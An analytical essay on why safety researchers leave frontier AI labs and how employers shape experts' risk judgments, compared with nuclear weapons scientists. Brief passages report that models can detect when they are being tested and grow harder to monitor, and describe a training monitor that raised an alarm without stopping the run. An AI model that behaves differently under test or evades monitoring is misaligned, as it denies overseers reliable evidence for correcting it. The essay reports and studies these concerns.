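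Others left Anthropic around the same time without public protest. VKTR, a technology news site, reports that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left to "start something new", and that the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI. Founding a company takes some optimism, though not necessarily about alignment. Someone who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI probably doesn't think only Anthropic can be trusted.

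A month later, Caitlin Kalinowski resigned as head of OpenAI's hardware and robotics operations. *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she objected to how the company was handling military work. Her objection would apply even if alignment were easy, because an AI system that does exactly what its users intend can still be used for surveillance.

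### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the risks, which two senior colleagues publicly confirmed, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

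Coxon was therefore rejecting the argument from comparative trust. He could accept that Anthropic was better than OpenAI and still think this wasn't a good enough reason to race. In an Axios interview (Mills 2026, *Scoop*), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it might, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

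His concern was partly technical. He said that models can now detect when people are testing them, and that more capable models are becoming harder to monitor. This affects how tractable alignment is, because researchers who can't trust their tests can't easily tell whether a fix has worked. He told Axios that this difficulty, combined with the pressure to win, finally made him quit.

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI, published in The Atlantic in October 2026, comes closest to addressing the belief that critics say labs select for. In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its rules for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he objected to "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases systems and strengthens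 safeguards when problems emerge. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he criticised the optimistic assumption that people will sort out problems as they arise.

Robinson argued that this method makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the systems become more powerful. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed account in Chinese, includes one of his examples. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model during training but did not stop the run, and staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. That delay would hardly matter for a chatbot that gives a rude answer, but a system that can break into other computers could do serious damage in that time.

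Robinson still thought careful work could make AI much safer, but he had lost faith in OpenAI's approach and pace. He wanted labs to borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wanted researchers to develop the science needed to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote of running such systems safely, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

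According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. This suggests another way hiring could select for optimism, even if managers don't ask applicants about alignment. A lab that hires mostly from the software industry, where a bad release can usually be fixed the next day, may end up with staff who expect to be able to fix their mistakes rather than having to prevent them, as reactor engineers do.

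OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Robinson's complaint, however, was largely about culture. He thought the company was too busy rushing from one launch to the next to consider major changes, and that pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

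### Zarkesh's argument about competitive altruism

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He published his letter to former colleagues in November 2026, about three months after leaving. The letter is the most detailed account by a former employee of how comparative trust can distort judgment.

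Zarkesh's argument starts from a belief he considers sincere, that the world would be better off if the people building human-level AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. If Anthropic's staff fit that description better than their rivals, keeping Anthropic ahead helps everyone. That reasoning makes it easier to justify weakening a safety principle to stay at the frontier, because falling behind would give influence to someone worse. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would do anything that risked falling behind.

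An invented example shows how much a lab's safety decisions can depend on its employees' opinion of their rivals. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab leads, and its staff believe the risk is 20% if a rival leads. The careful lab can keep its lead only by dropping a precaution, which would raise its own risk to 15%. Dropping the precaution then appears to reduce the risk by five percentage points. But if the rival's true risk is only 12%, dropping it increases the risk by three points, even though nobody acted selfishly or misjudged their own technology.

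Zarkesh thinks this reasoning helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on AI capabilities. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He also cites safety policies that gave way to competition, including the earlier promise to pause. But these changes could also have happened because Anthropic's leaders learned that they needed stronger models to do useful safety research, or to be heard by governments.

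Zarkesh next argues that a kinder view of its competitors would weaken Anthropic's case for pushing ahead. He worries that this gives the company an institutional reason to remain pessimistic about their intentions, especially those of OpenAI and Sam Altman. Employees also have a personal reason, because people who take pride in their altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh found that possibility harder to dismiss as he saw other labs come to share Anthropic's concerns.

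He did not notice how far this had affected his own thinking while he worked there. His biases were hard to recognise because the intelligent, well-meaning people around him shared them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, adds that he used to call the company's culture a "hive mind". Even so, he had not realised that distrust could turn some of Anthropic's most important potential partners into enemies.

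Zarkesh considers lost cooperation the main harm. He argues that labs can't agree to slow down together without some trust, because outside inspectors will still face ambiguous cases. He praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, without any assurance that competitors would do the same, and complained that Dario Amodei gave this disclosure only one sentence. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) centres on his argument that Anthropic can hardly lead by example if it has alienated the companies it hopes to influence. He wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

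Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic, his former employer, selects for altruistic staff and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He praises the company's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, and its efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks. He also credits it with sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But he objects that these benefits may not make up for speeding up the race and making cooperation harder.

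Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the letter publicly. But on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, while arguing that the measure is easy to game. This is some evidence that Anthropic can respond to a rival's goodwill. However, Zarkesh predicted that it would find perfectly reasonable objections to almost any mechanism, and Kaplan's criticism could be convenient for Anthropic as well as correct.

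Zarkesh's whole argument has the same difficulty, because an incentive to distrust OpenAI doesn't show that the distrust is mistaken. Anthropic's founders had worked there, and Leike's complaints in 2024 and Robinson's in 2026 give outsiders independent reasons for concern. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical causes. His case would be stronger if he showed that Anthropic's staff judged the same conduct more harshly at OpenAI than at their own company. An experiment could test this by giving employees descriptions of safety decisions and varying which lab had supposedly made them.

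### What the cases have in common

The table classifies each case by what the leavers' public explanations suggest changed. A dash means the explanations give no clear sign of a change.

| Case | Risk estimate | Tractability | Comparative trust | Trust in leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2021 | – | – | Fell for OpenAI | Fell |
| Leike, 2024 | – | – | – | Fell |
| Sharma, February 2026 | – | – | – | Perhaps fell |
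| Coxon, September 2026 | – | Perhaps fell, over monitoring | No longer justified racing | Fell |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Perhaps rose | Fell for trial and error at speed | – | Fell |
| Zarkesh, November 2026 | – | – | Fell | Mixed |

Nobody in the table resigned because they had decided alignment was impossible. These departures could still have made the labs' staff more hopeful about alignment on average, if people who distrust a lab's leaders also tend to have more doubts about its research. But Leike distrusted his lab's leaders and was still optimistic about alignment, so an outsider can't assume the two kinds of doubt go together. The cases are better evidence that labs lose people who distrust them, which would leave the remaining staff with more confidence in their leaders.

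People who think alignment is impossible may be missing because they rarely join labs, leave quietly, or stay for other reasons. Dismissals affect the average the same way resignations do, so a full count would have to include people such as the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026.

### How far to trust people who have left

Former employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, and they can speak more freely than people who still need the job. Coxon could compare two labs. He also gave up his Anthropic shares by quitting after four months, since they would have vested after six. He said this left him with nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation, which is a good answer to the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies.

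Giving up a fortune to leave a lab shows that someone is sincere, but it also gives them a reason not to reconsider, because it would be painful to decide that the principle they left over was wrong. Even leavers with no such motive will tend to overrate the case for leaving, because people who underrated it stayed.

Leaving a lab also changes whom people talk to, which can change their views. After he quit, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and came away much more convinced of some of the doubts that had led him to leave. He may have learned things that would also persuade his old colleagues. But a recruit who spent three months talking to enthusiastic new colleagues could similarly report becoming more convinced that joining was right.

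Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms later in the month the article appeared. William Saunders, who had resigned from the superalignment team in February 2024, answered "no comment" when people asked why. Departure letters written before the change therefore over-represent people who were unusually willing to risk their money.

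Leavers' observations are usually better evidence than their conclusions, and the most useful observations are often those that don't help their case. Coxon, for example, had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic, and Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. Coxon and Zarkesh both describe excessive suspicion of OpenAI, which makes each account more credible, although Zarkesh may have read Coxon's remarks before writing his own.

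We can't tell from the number of letters how common such doubts are among the people who stay. We would expect five public resignations from a lab with 100 doubters if 5% of them quit and explained why, but also from a lab with 500 doubters if 1% did.

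## How nuclear weapons scientists decided to join, stay or leave

Public resignations reveal little about people who had the same doubts and stayed. Far more evidence survives about the scientists who built nuclear weapons. Some wrote memoirs or gave interviews, others voted in a secret wartime poll, and an anthropologist later spent years among their successors. These sources cover people who refused the work, one who left it, and many who continued after their original reason no longer applied.

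### Meitner, Rabi and Rotblat

The Manhattan Project was the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its weapon designers worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Lise Meitner was an obvious recruit because she had helped discover and explain nuclear fission, the process that powers the bomb. When invited to join, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service dates her reply to 1942, but Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, which cites a biography, gives 1943.

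According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Meitner had foreseen the explosive potential of fission, so her refusal did not come from thinking the bomb was impossible. She had fled Nazi Germany and knew what a German victory would mean. Scientific American's *How Antisemitism and Professional Betrayal Marred Lise Meitner’s Scientific Legacy* describes her as horrified at the thought of an atomic bomb. Her short answer does not show how likely she thought a German bomb was, or whether any likelihood would have changed her mind.

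Isidor Rabi's refusal to join depended more on what he thought the project could achieve. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, an essay critical of nuclear weapons, recounts that Oppenheimer offered to make Rabi associate director of Los Alamos. Rabi was developing radar and thought the Allies could lose the war without enough of it, whereas the bomb was a long shot. He also disliked bombing, and his wife did not want to move. His colleague Robert Bacher said that many people at the radar laboratory thought it crazy to move physicists to "this fool's project". This is the nearest wartime equivalent of selecting entrants by how tractable they think the problem is, because people who doubted that the bomb would matter in time had a reason to stay away. The selection was imperfect, though, since Bacher moved to Los Alamos and Rabi did some consulting there.

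Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, recalled in the museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* that he had found the idea of using his knowledge to make an atomic bomb "abhorrent". He joined anyway because he feared that Germany would build one first. According to a summary of an interview with him, held by Digital Commonwealth, he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. So he could join without changing his moral view of the weapon.

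Rotblat began to doubt this reason soon after he reached Los Alamos in early 1944. Even with enormous resources, the Americans were still far from finishing the bomb, so Germany seemed unlikely to build one first. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said at dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article about leaving, Rotblat called this "a disagreeable shock", because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he worried about a nuclear arms race after the war.

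Rotblat nevertheless stayed for most of the year. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

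Rotblat's reason for joining was unusually easy to test, because intelligence officers could find out whether Germany was building a bomb. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed after it no longer applied. Rotblat wrote that they most often cited scientific curiosity and wanted to see whether the theory worked before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought even these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

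This classification was made by one man who disagreed with the colleagues he was describing, and it is based partly on conversations long after the war. But it may explain why so few scientists left when their original reason for joining was gone. A scientist who joined because he feared Germany could also be curious, ambitious and worried about Japan, and any of those motives might be enough to keep him there.

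Rotblat's colleagues also had no chance to consider his reasons for leaving, which might have changed some minds. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He showed that parts of it were fabricated, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. By contrast, Jacob Coxon could publish his reasons for leaving Anthropic.

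### Why Robert Wilson stayed

Robert Wilson, another physicist, had been a pacifist before the war. In the museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalled that his project at Princeton was closing down when Oppenheimer recruited him and about twenty colleagues as a group. He had moral questions from the start. Oppenheimer always changed the subject when Wilson asked why the Soviet Union, an ally, was not involved. Wilson foresaw terrible problems after the war if it was left out.

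In early 1945, Wilson put up notices for a meeting about the impact of "the gadget", as people at Los Alamos called the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with security officers, but Wilson went ahead. About twenty people met in a laboratory building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. If they didn't know that atomic bombs were possible, they would design a peace unsuited to a world with such weapons. Wilson and his friends also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. They generally agreed that they should build and demonstrate it or, as Wilson put it, "we came to the rationalization".

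The circumstances of the meeting favoured continuing. The director of the laboratory argued for it, everyone in the room was already building the bomb, and Wilson knew of nobody who had left. But an impartial outsider could also have found the director's argument reasonable, so the meeting is not a clear case of persuasion. The argument justified only a demonstration, and the people who accepted it could not decide how the government would use the bomb. According to Lamperti, Wilson urged Oppenheimer to have the bomb demonstrated in an uninhabited area, and was intensely depressed by the news of Hiroshima.

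Other scientists had misunderstood their employer in the same way. Samuel Goudsmit led the scientific side of Alsos, the mission that investigated Germany's nuclear research. When he found that Germany had no bomb, he told an army major it was wonderful that the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied that "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it". Goudsmit's private reason for supporting the project did not influence what the army would do with the bomb.

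Wilson gave inconsistent accounts of his decision. About 25 years after the first atomic test, he wrote that it had never occurred to him to reconsider his work when Germany was defeated, and that as far as he knew none of his friends had raised the idea. But the meeting he described in 1982 was about whether Germany's defeat should change their work. Both accounts could be true if the meeting had settled the matter in his mind before Germany surrendered in May, or his memory may have changed. Either way, a researcher who asked him why he stayed would have heard a very different answer in 1970 than in 1982.

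He consistently regretted the result. "I'd like to have stopped," he said of the months after Germany's defeat. "I can't understand why I didn't." He returned to pacifism after the war and took no part in secret projects. Working at Los Alamos may have suppressed his earlier beliefs, but his job there ended at about the same time as the war, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the change.

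### What the Chicago scientists wanted

Leo Szilard was one of the first people to worry about atomic bombs. In 1939 he tried to persuade physicists in several countries to stop publishing research on chain reactions, and he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. By 1945, when Germany was losing, he was trying to stop the United States from using the bomb that his letter had helped to bring about. He thought the country should not reveal the weapon until it had a clear plan for controlling it after the war, but he did not think the project had been a mistake from the beginning.

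Szilard worked at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, where many colleagues shared his concern. In June 1945 a group led by the Nobel laureate James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb over an uninhabited area in front of representatives of the future United Nations (La Radioactivité, *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*). A panel of senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer, rejected the idea, advising that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Ptak, 2008).

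In July 1945, Szilard circulated a petition to President Truman about the moral responsibilities that came with the bomb. In the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, a scientist who signed the petition at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalls meetings about the political consequences of atomic energy. Edward Teller, at Los Alamos, at first agreed with Szilard that the weapon's developers had a special responsibility to advise on its use. He changed his mind after Oppenheimer argued that scientists had no special expertise in world politics and should defer to those with more experience. Thomsen writes in *Chapter 7*, a teaching guide that draws on Teller's memoirs, that Oppenheimer himself played a role in the decision about the bomb's use.

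Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, asked its director, Farrington Daniels, to poll the scientists there in July 1945. Daniels gave five options to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
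|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest with fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
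| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People on both sides could find support in these figures. The two options that offered Japan another chance to surrender after a demonstration together received 72% of the votes. But 87% chose an option that allowed full use of the bomb in the end, and 13% wanted to rule it out. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also ambiguous, because it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base.

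About a third of the eligible scientists did not vote, which would be roughly 75 people. Even if all of them had opposed all military use, 58% of the whole group would still have accepted some. But the section chiefs chose whom to ask, and Daniels did not poll Los Alamos. He also didn't ask whether the United States should have built the bomb, so the results can't show how many scientists regretted joining.

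The poll does show that people who had joined the same project, under the same secrecy, could disagree widely about what to do with the bomb. They had agreed that they needed to build it before Germany did, but that did not commit them to a view on whether to drop it on Japan. Similarly, a frontier lab's staff could agree that their company should lead and still disagree about when it should stop.

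### When the hydrogen bomb became feasible

The hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to make an all-out effort to build one. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which included Rabi. According to Lamperti, the committee unanimously advised against the effort. Most members added that such a bomb "should never be produced". Rabi and the physicist Enrico Fermi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and proposed that countries pledge not to develop it. They argued that other countries could detect a test without inspectors, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if a country broke the pledge.

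President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, before anyone had a workable design. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. At a 1954 hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, but that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He added that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

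Oppenheimer said this in his own defense, though people often quote it as a confession that technical success overrides moral doubt. His accusers held his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him, so it helped him to describe his opposition as a technical judgment that he had dropped when the facts changed. That explanation does not fit the whole record, because in 1949 he had signed the statement that the bomb should never be produced, and a better design does not answer that objection. Rabi, who had made an even stronger moral objection, still defended the committee's conclusions at the hearing.

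Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, changed his position more gradually. In 1949 he considered joining Teller's work on the hydrogen bomb but declined after talking with his friend Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such weapons would leave behind. He campaigned publicly against the bomb in early 1950. After the Korean War began that summer, he agreed to do some work on it, hoping to show it was impossible. Once Teller and Ulam had found their design, he reasoned that the Soviet Union could find it too, and in 1952 he spent several months at Los Alamos helping to develop the bomb. He also thought that someone else would do the work if he refused, and that he might be able to support disarmament from inside. He later had misgivings about his decision.

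Finding that the bomb could be built therefore affected whether some scientists would help build it. This was partly reasonable, because a workable design made a Soviet hydrogen bomb more likely. But the discovery also strengthened the case for a pledge, and anyone who only became keener to build overlooked this. Suppose a physicist in 1949 thought there was a 20% chance that a hydrogen bomb could work. If it could, the chance that the Soviet Union would build one was 60% if the United States raced ahead, and 40% if the two countries agreed a pledge. The pledge would then lower the chance of a Soviet hydrogen bomb by 4 percentage points, from 12% to 8%. Once the physicist knew that the bomb could work, the pledge would lower it by 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

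It is also hard to measure how much the design affected scientists' decisions, because between the committee's advice and the 1951 breakthrough, Truman decided to go ahead and the Korean War began. Bethe started working on the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make it.

### Gusterson's fieldwork at Livermore

The wartime scientists had very little time to decide. Later scientists chose the work as a peacetime career, and the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how they came to justify it. Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco, but a debate with a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, impressed him. In 1987 he moved to Livermore to begin the research that became his book *Nuclear Rites*.

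Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could see little of the laboratory beyond its cafeteria. He began with one contact, whose father worked there and gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. He shared homes with laboratory employees, went to church with them and joined their sports leagues. In a later talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he recalled finding more liberals than conservatives, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some of the scientists had protested against the Vietnam War or been active in the civil rights movement. About 70% of the scientists he spoke to were active Christians.

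Few of the weapons scientists had joined because of their views on nuclear weapons. They talked instead about supercomputers, lasers, teamwork and not having to wear a tie. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that many wanted to avoid the low pay and constant grant applications of a university career, and the limits on research in industry. A professor told Gusterson that his gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the ruthlessly competitive ones became professors.

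Yet these varied people justified their work in much the same way. They thought nuclear weapons kept the peace and that nobody would ever use them. Some thought it more ethical to work on nuclear weapons than on napalm or landmines, which are made to be used. Most also thought that Western countries were stable and rational enough to have nuclear weapons, but that countries such as Iran and North Korea were not. That belief resembles comparative trust, with countries in place of companies.

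Gusterson argued that the laboratory gradually shaped its recruits' beliefs and feelings. A passage from his book quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, an organisation critical of the weapons laboratories, describes how it turns newcomers' fears and excitement "to the service of nuclear deterrence". He identified several parts of this process:

- Security checks made scientists feel that they belonged to a select community, and discouraged them from going to peace activists' meetings.
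- Secrecy kept them from discussing their work with outsiders. One wife first learned about her husband's project when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.
- Colleagues rarely discussed ethics together. Scientist after scientist told Gusterson that he was lucky to have found them, because they thought about ethics and their colleagues didn't.
- Nuclear tests gave them a sense of mastery. Each successful test suggested that competent people could control the weapons, and this confidence spread to the belief that governments could control them too.

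The last of these resembles a mistake an AI researcher could make. A successful test is good evidence that a bomb works as its designers predicted, but hardly any evidence about how a president will behave in a crisis. Similarly, repeated success at fixing today's models could make researchers more confident that companies and governments will handle much stronger ones responsibly, although their experiments did not test that.

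American weapons scientists still share deterrence as a justification for their work, although the Cold War and US nuclear testing have ended. Scoles (2025) found that people at the three American weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, described deterrence in "eerily similar language", with stock phrases such as "a credible deterrent".

### Selection or persuasion at Livermore

Gusterson's findings are compatible with both persuasion and selection. Liberals and conservatives joined mostly for the work and ended up with the same belief, which suggests that the laboratory persuaded them. But recruits with different politics may already have had similar views about nuclear weapons, because physicists who shared Meitner's view would not have applied. Suppose 60% of all physicists accept deterrence, as do 85% of those who take jobs at Livermore, and the share among these recruits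 rises to 95% after some years. Selection would then account for 25 points of the final 35-point gap between these recruits and all physicists, even if the laboratory had the same mix of liberals and conservatives as the profession.

Gusterson met most of his subjects after they had joined, so he relied on their memories of their earlier views. Friends who recommend one another for interviews may also think alike, and some of those who disagreed had probably already left. One scientist who had been terrified by an above-ground explosion eventually stopped working on weapons, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). Donald King, an administrator at the laboratory, quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement. Leaving was hard for scientists because they could not show other employers much of their work. This may have kept some doubters in their jobs and given them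 a motive to stop doubting.

King's account also suggests that some employees had no opinion to change. He thought most had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about whether it was moral. The laboratory may have given these people their first justification for the work, and a study that looked only for people who changed their minds would miss them.

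Gusterson's change of mind is informative because the laboratory did not employ him. MIT News reported that he had come to see the scientists' work as "important and honorable", but in the passage it quotes from his book, he uses those words for what the scientist he debated believed. In his later talk, he still questioned the scientists' faith that nobody would ever launch the missiles. After living among them for years, he seems to have gained respect for them without coming to share their belief in deterrence.

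Critics of the study have mostly had other complaints. The MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who had studied another atomic weapons facility, considered Gusterson's liking for his subjects a strength of the book. But he complained that Gusterson relied on academic theories that deny any clear right and wrong, and so avoided judging whether the scientists were right. The reviewer believed that they were wrong and "blinded by their investment in their work", but allowed that they might be right. He also thought that Gusterson had misread peace activists by explaining their protests as personal fear. The activists the reviewer had interviewed were more worried about the world they would leave behind. Yee (1998), in *Nuclear Rites*, noted that secrecy forced Gusterson to rely on interviews instead of watching people work, but still recommended the book, which ends with comments from nine of the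 people it describes, including laboratory workers and activists.

Gusterson's findings don't settle whether the scientists were right. If deterrence has prevented a world war, social pressure could have led them to the right conclusion.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The nuclear cases are most useful for showing how people can keep working after their original reason has gone. Many scientists came to Los Alamos because of the race with Germany. When that race ended, they could find other reasons to stay, such as the war with Japan, the future of the United Nations or curiosity. A new reason can be a good one, so changing reasons is not in itself a sign of bias. A fair test is whether the new reason would have been enough to make the person join in the first place. Rotblat joined only to deter Hitler, and by that test he had no reason to stay. AI researchers who joined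 a lab because they distrusted its rivals could apply the same test if those rivals became more careful.

Some weapons workers also relieved their discomfort by pointing to safety. In a passage published by the Los Alamos Study Group, a Sandia engineer who designed computer simulations of weapons components admitted that this was weapons work, but said he could make other people feel better by telling them that most of the components he worked on were safety mechanisms. Such mechanisms may well have prevented accidents, but they did not settle whether the country should have the weapons, just as a useful safety method does not settle whether a lab should train a stronger model.

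The comparison is much weaker for optimism about alignment, the belief that critics say frontier labs select for. The Manhattan Project's founders thought that the bomb was necessary. They did not need to believe that anyone could make it safe, and they expected people to decide when it exploded. Recruits who join a frontier lab hoping to solve alignment are betting that researchers can control a system that may become more capable than the researchers themselves. Too much optimism about this could help to cause a catastrophe, whereas a physicist who was too optimistic about the bomb would have built one that failed to explode.

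A later dispute at Livermore is more relevant to the question of tractability. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Livermore was developing an X-ray laser that might have become part of the shield. Roy Woodruff, who worked there, became concerned that people were overselling the laser's progress and creating too much optimism about the whole plan. The American Physical Society then set up a study group on such weapons, and the Defense Department gave it access to classified information. According to Thomsen, the society went on to stress the tremendous uncertainty about the technology the shield needed. Outsiders who saw secret evidence did not share the programme's confidence, which suggests that the confidence did not come entirely from what insiders had learned. But supporters of the programme disputed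 the group's report, and one exaggerated project doesn't show that weapons scientists were usually too optimistic.

The nuclear cases also differ from AI labs because they involved war, secrecy and state employment. Wilson and Rotblat made their decisions while thousands of people were dying every day, and Rotblat needed permission to leave. Livermore's scientists worked in peacetime, but they still could not publish much of their work or discuss it at home. Employees of AI labs can talk to critics, leave for a competitor and explain their reasons in public, so their colleagues' views should influence them less than at Los Alamos or Livermore. But their financial interest can be much larger, because they may own shares in the lab, while a government physicist had only a salary and a pension to protect.

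## How far to discount a risk judgment because of the expert's employer

Shares and salaries give employees of frontier labs a possible motive to misjudge the danger of AI, so a listener may want to correct what they say. An affiliation discount adjusts an expert's stated judgment to allow for the influence of whoever employs or funds the expert. Despite the name, it can raise a figure as well as lower it, and it applies to a charity that warns about AI as much as to a company that builds it. A listener could apply it in five steps:

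1. Decide which way the employer's interest pushes the judgment.
2. Estimate how strongly it pushes, using what researchers have measured in other fields.
3. Look for statements that go against that interest, and discount them less.
4. Check the expert's reasons, and rely on those instead of the expert's word where possible.
5. Adjust the figure, and decide how much weight to give it alongside other people's.

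### Do labs gain from denial or from hype?

People disagree about how a lab's interests bias its claims about risk. Some critics say labs play down the danger so that they can keep building. Others say labs exaggerate it to make their products sound powerful or to shape regulation.

A lab could gain a lot by playing down the danger, because fear might lead governments to halt its training runs and employees to leave. Consistent with this, OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, which suggests he felt his job discouraged warnings. Leo Gao's account of the pressures inside labs also suggests that they encourage denial.

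In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He thinks companies exploited old tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He was dismayed that journalists barely questioned where Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's warnings came from, and assumed that the people building AI must know best.

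A company could gain from such warnings. Investors may pay more for its shares if its technology sounds powerful enough to end the world. Officials may invite its executives to help write the rules, and those rules may cost small competitors more than they cost the company. Talk of extinction can also distract people from the harm existing products do.

Ball's history has a weakness, though. As he notes, people have been giving these warnings for years, notably in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose the labs, give starker warnings than the labs do. So the companies didn't invent the story, though they may have spread it. Ball also thinks the industry now seems to believe its own myth. If he is right, employees can exaggerate the risk even when they are sincere.

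Both accounts could be partly right, because they concern different beliefs. A company gains most if people think its technology is extremely powerful and that its staff can make it safe.

| Judgment | What a lab gains by overstating it | What a lab gains by understating it | Likely push |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be very capable | Investment and customers | Less pressure for regulation | Up |
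| AI could cause a catastrophe | Attention and influence over rules | Freedom to keep building | Disputed |
| Alignment is tractable | Recruits and permission to continue | Little | Up |
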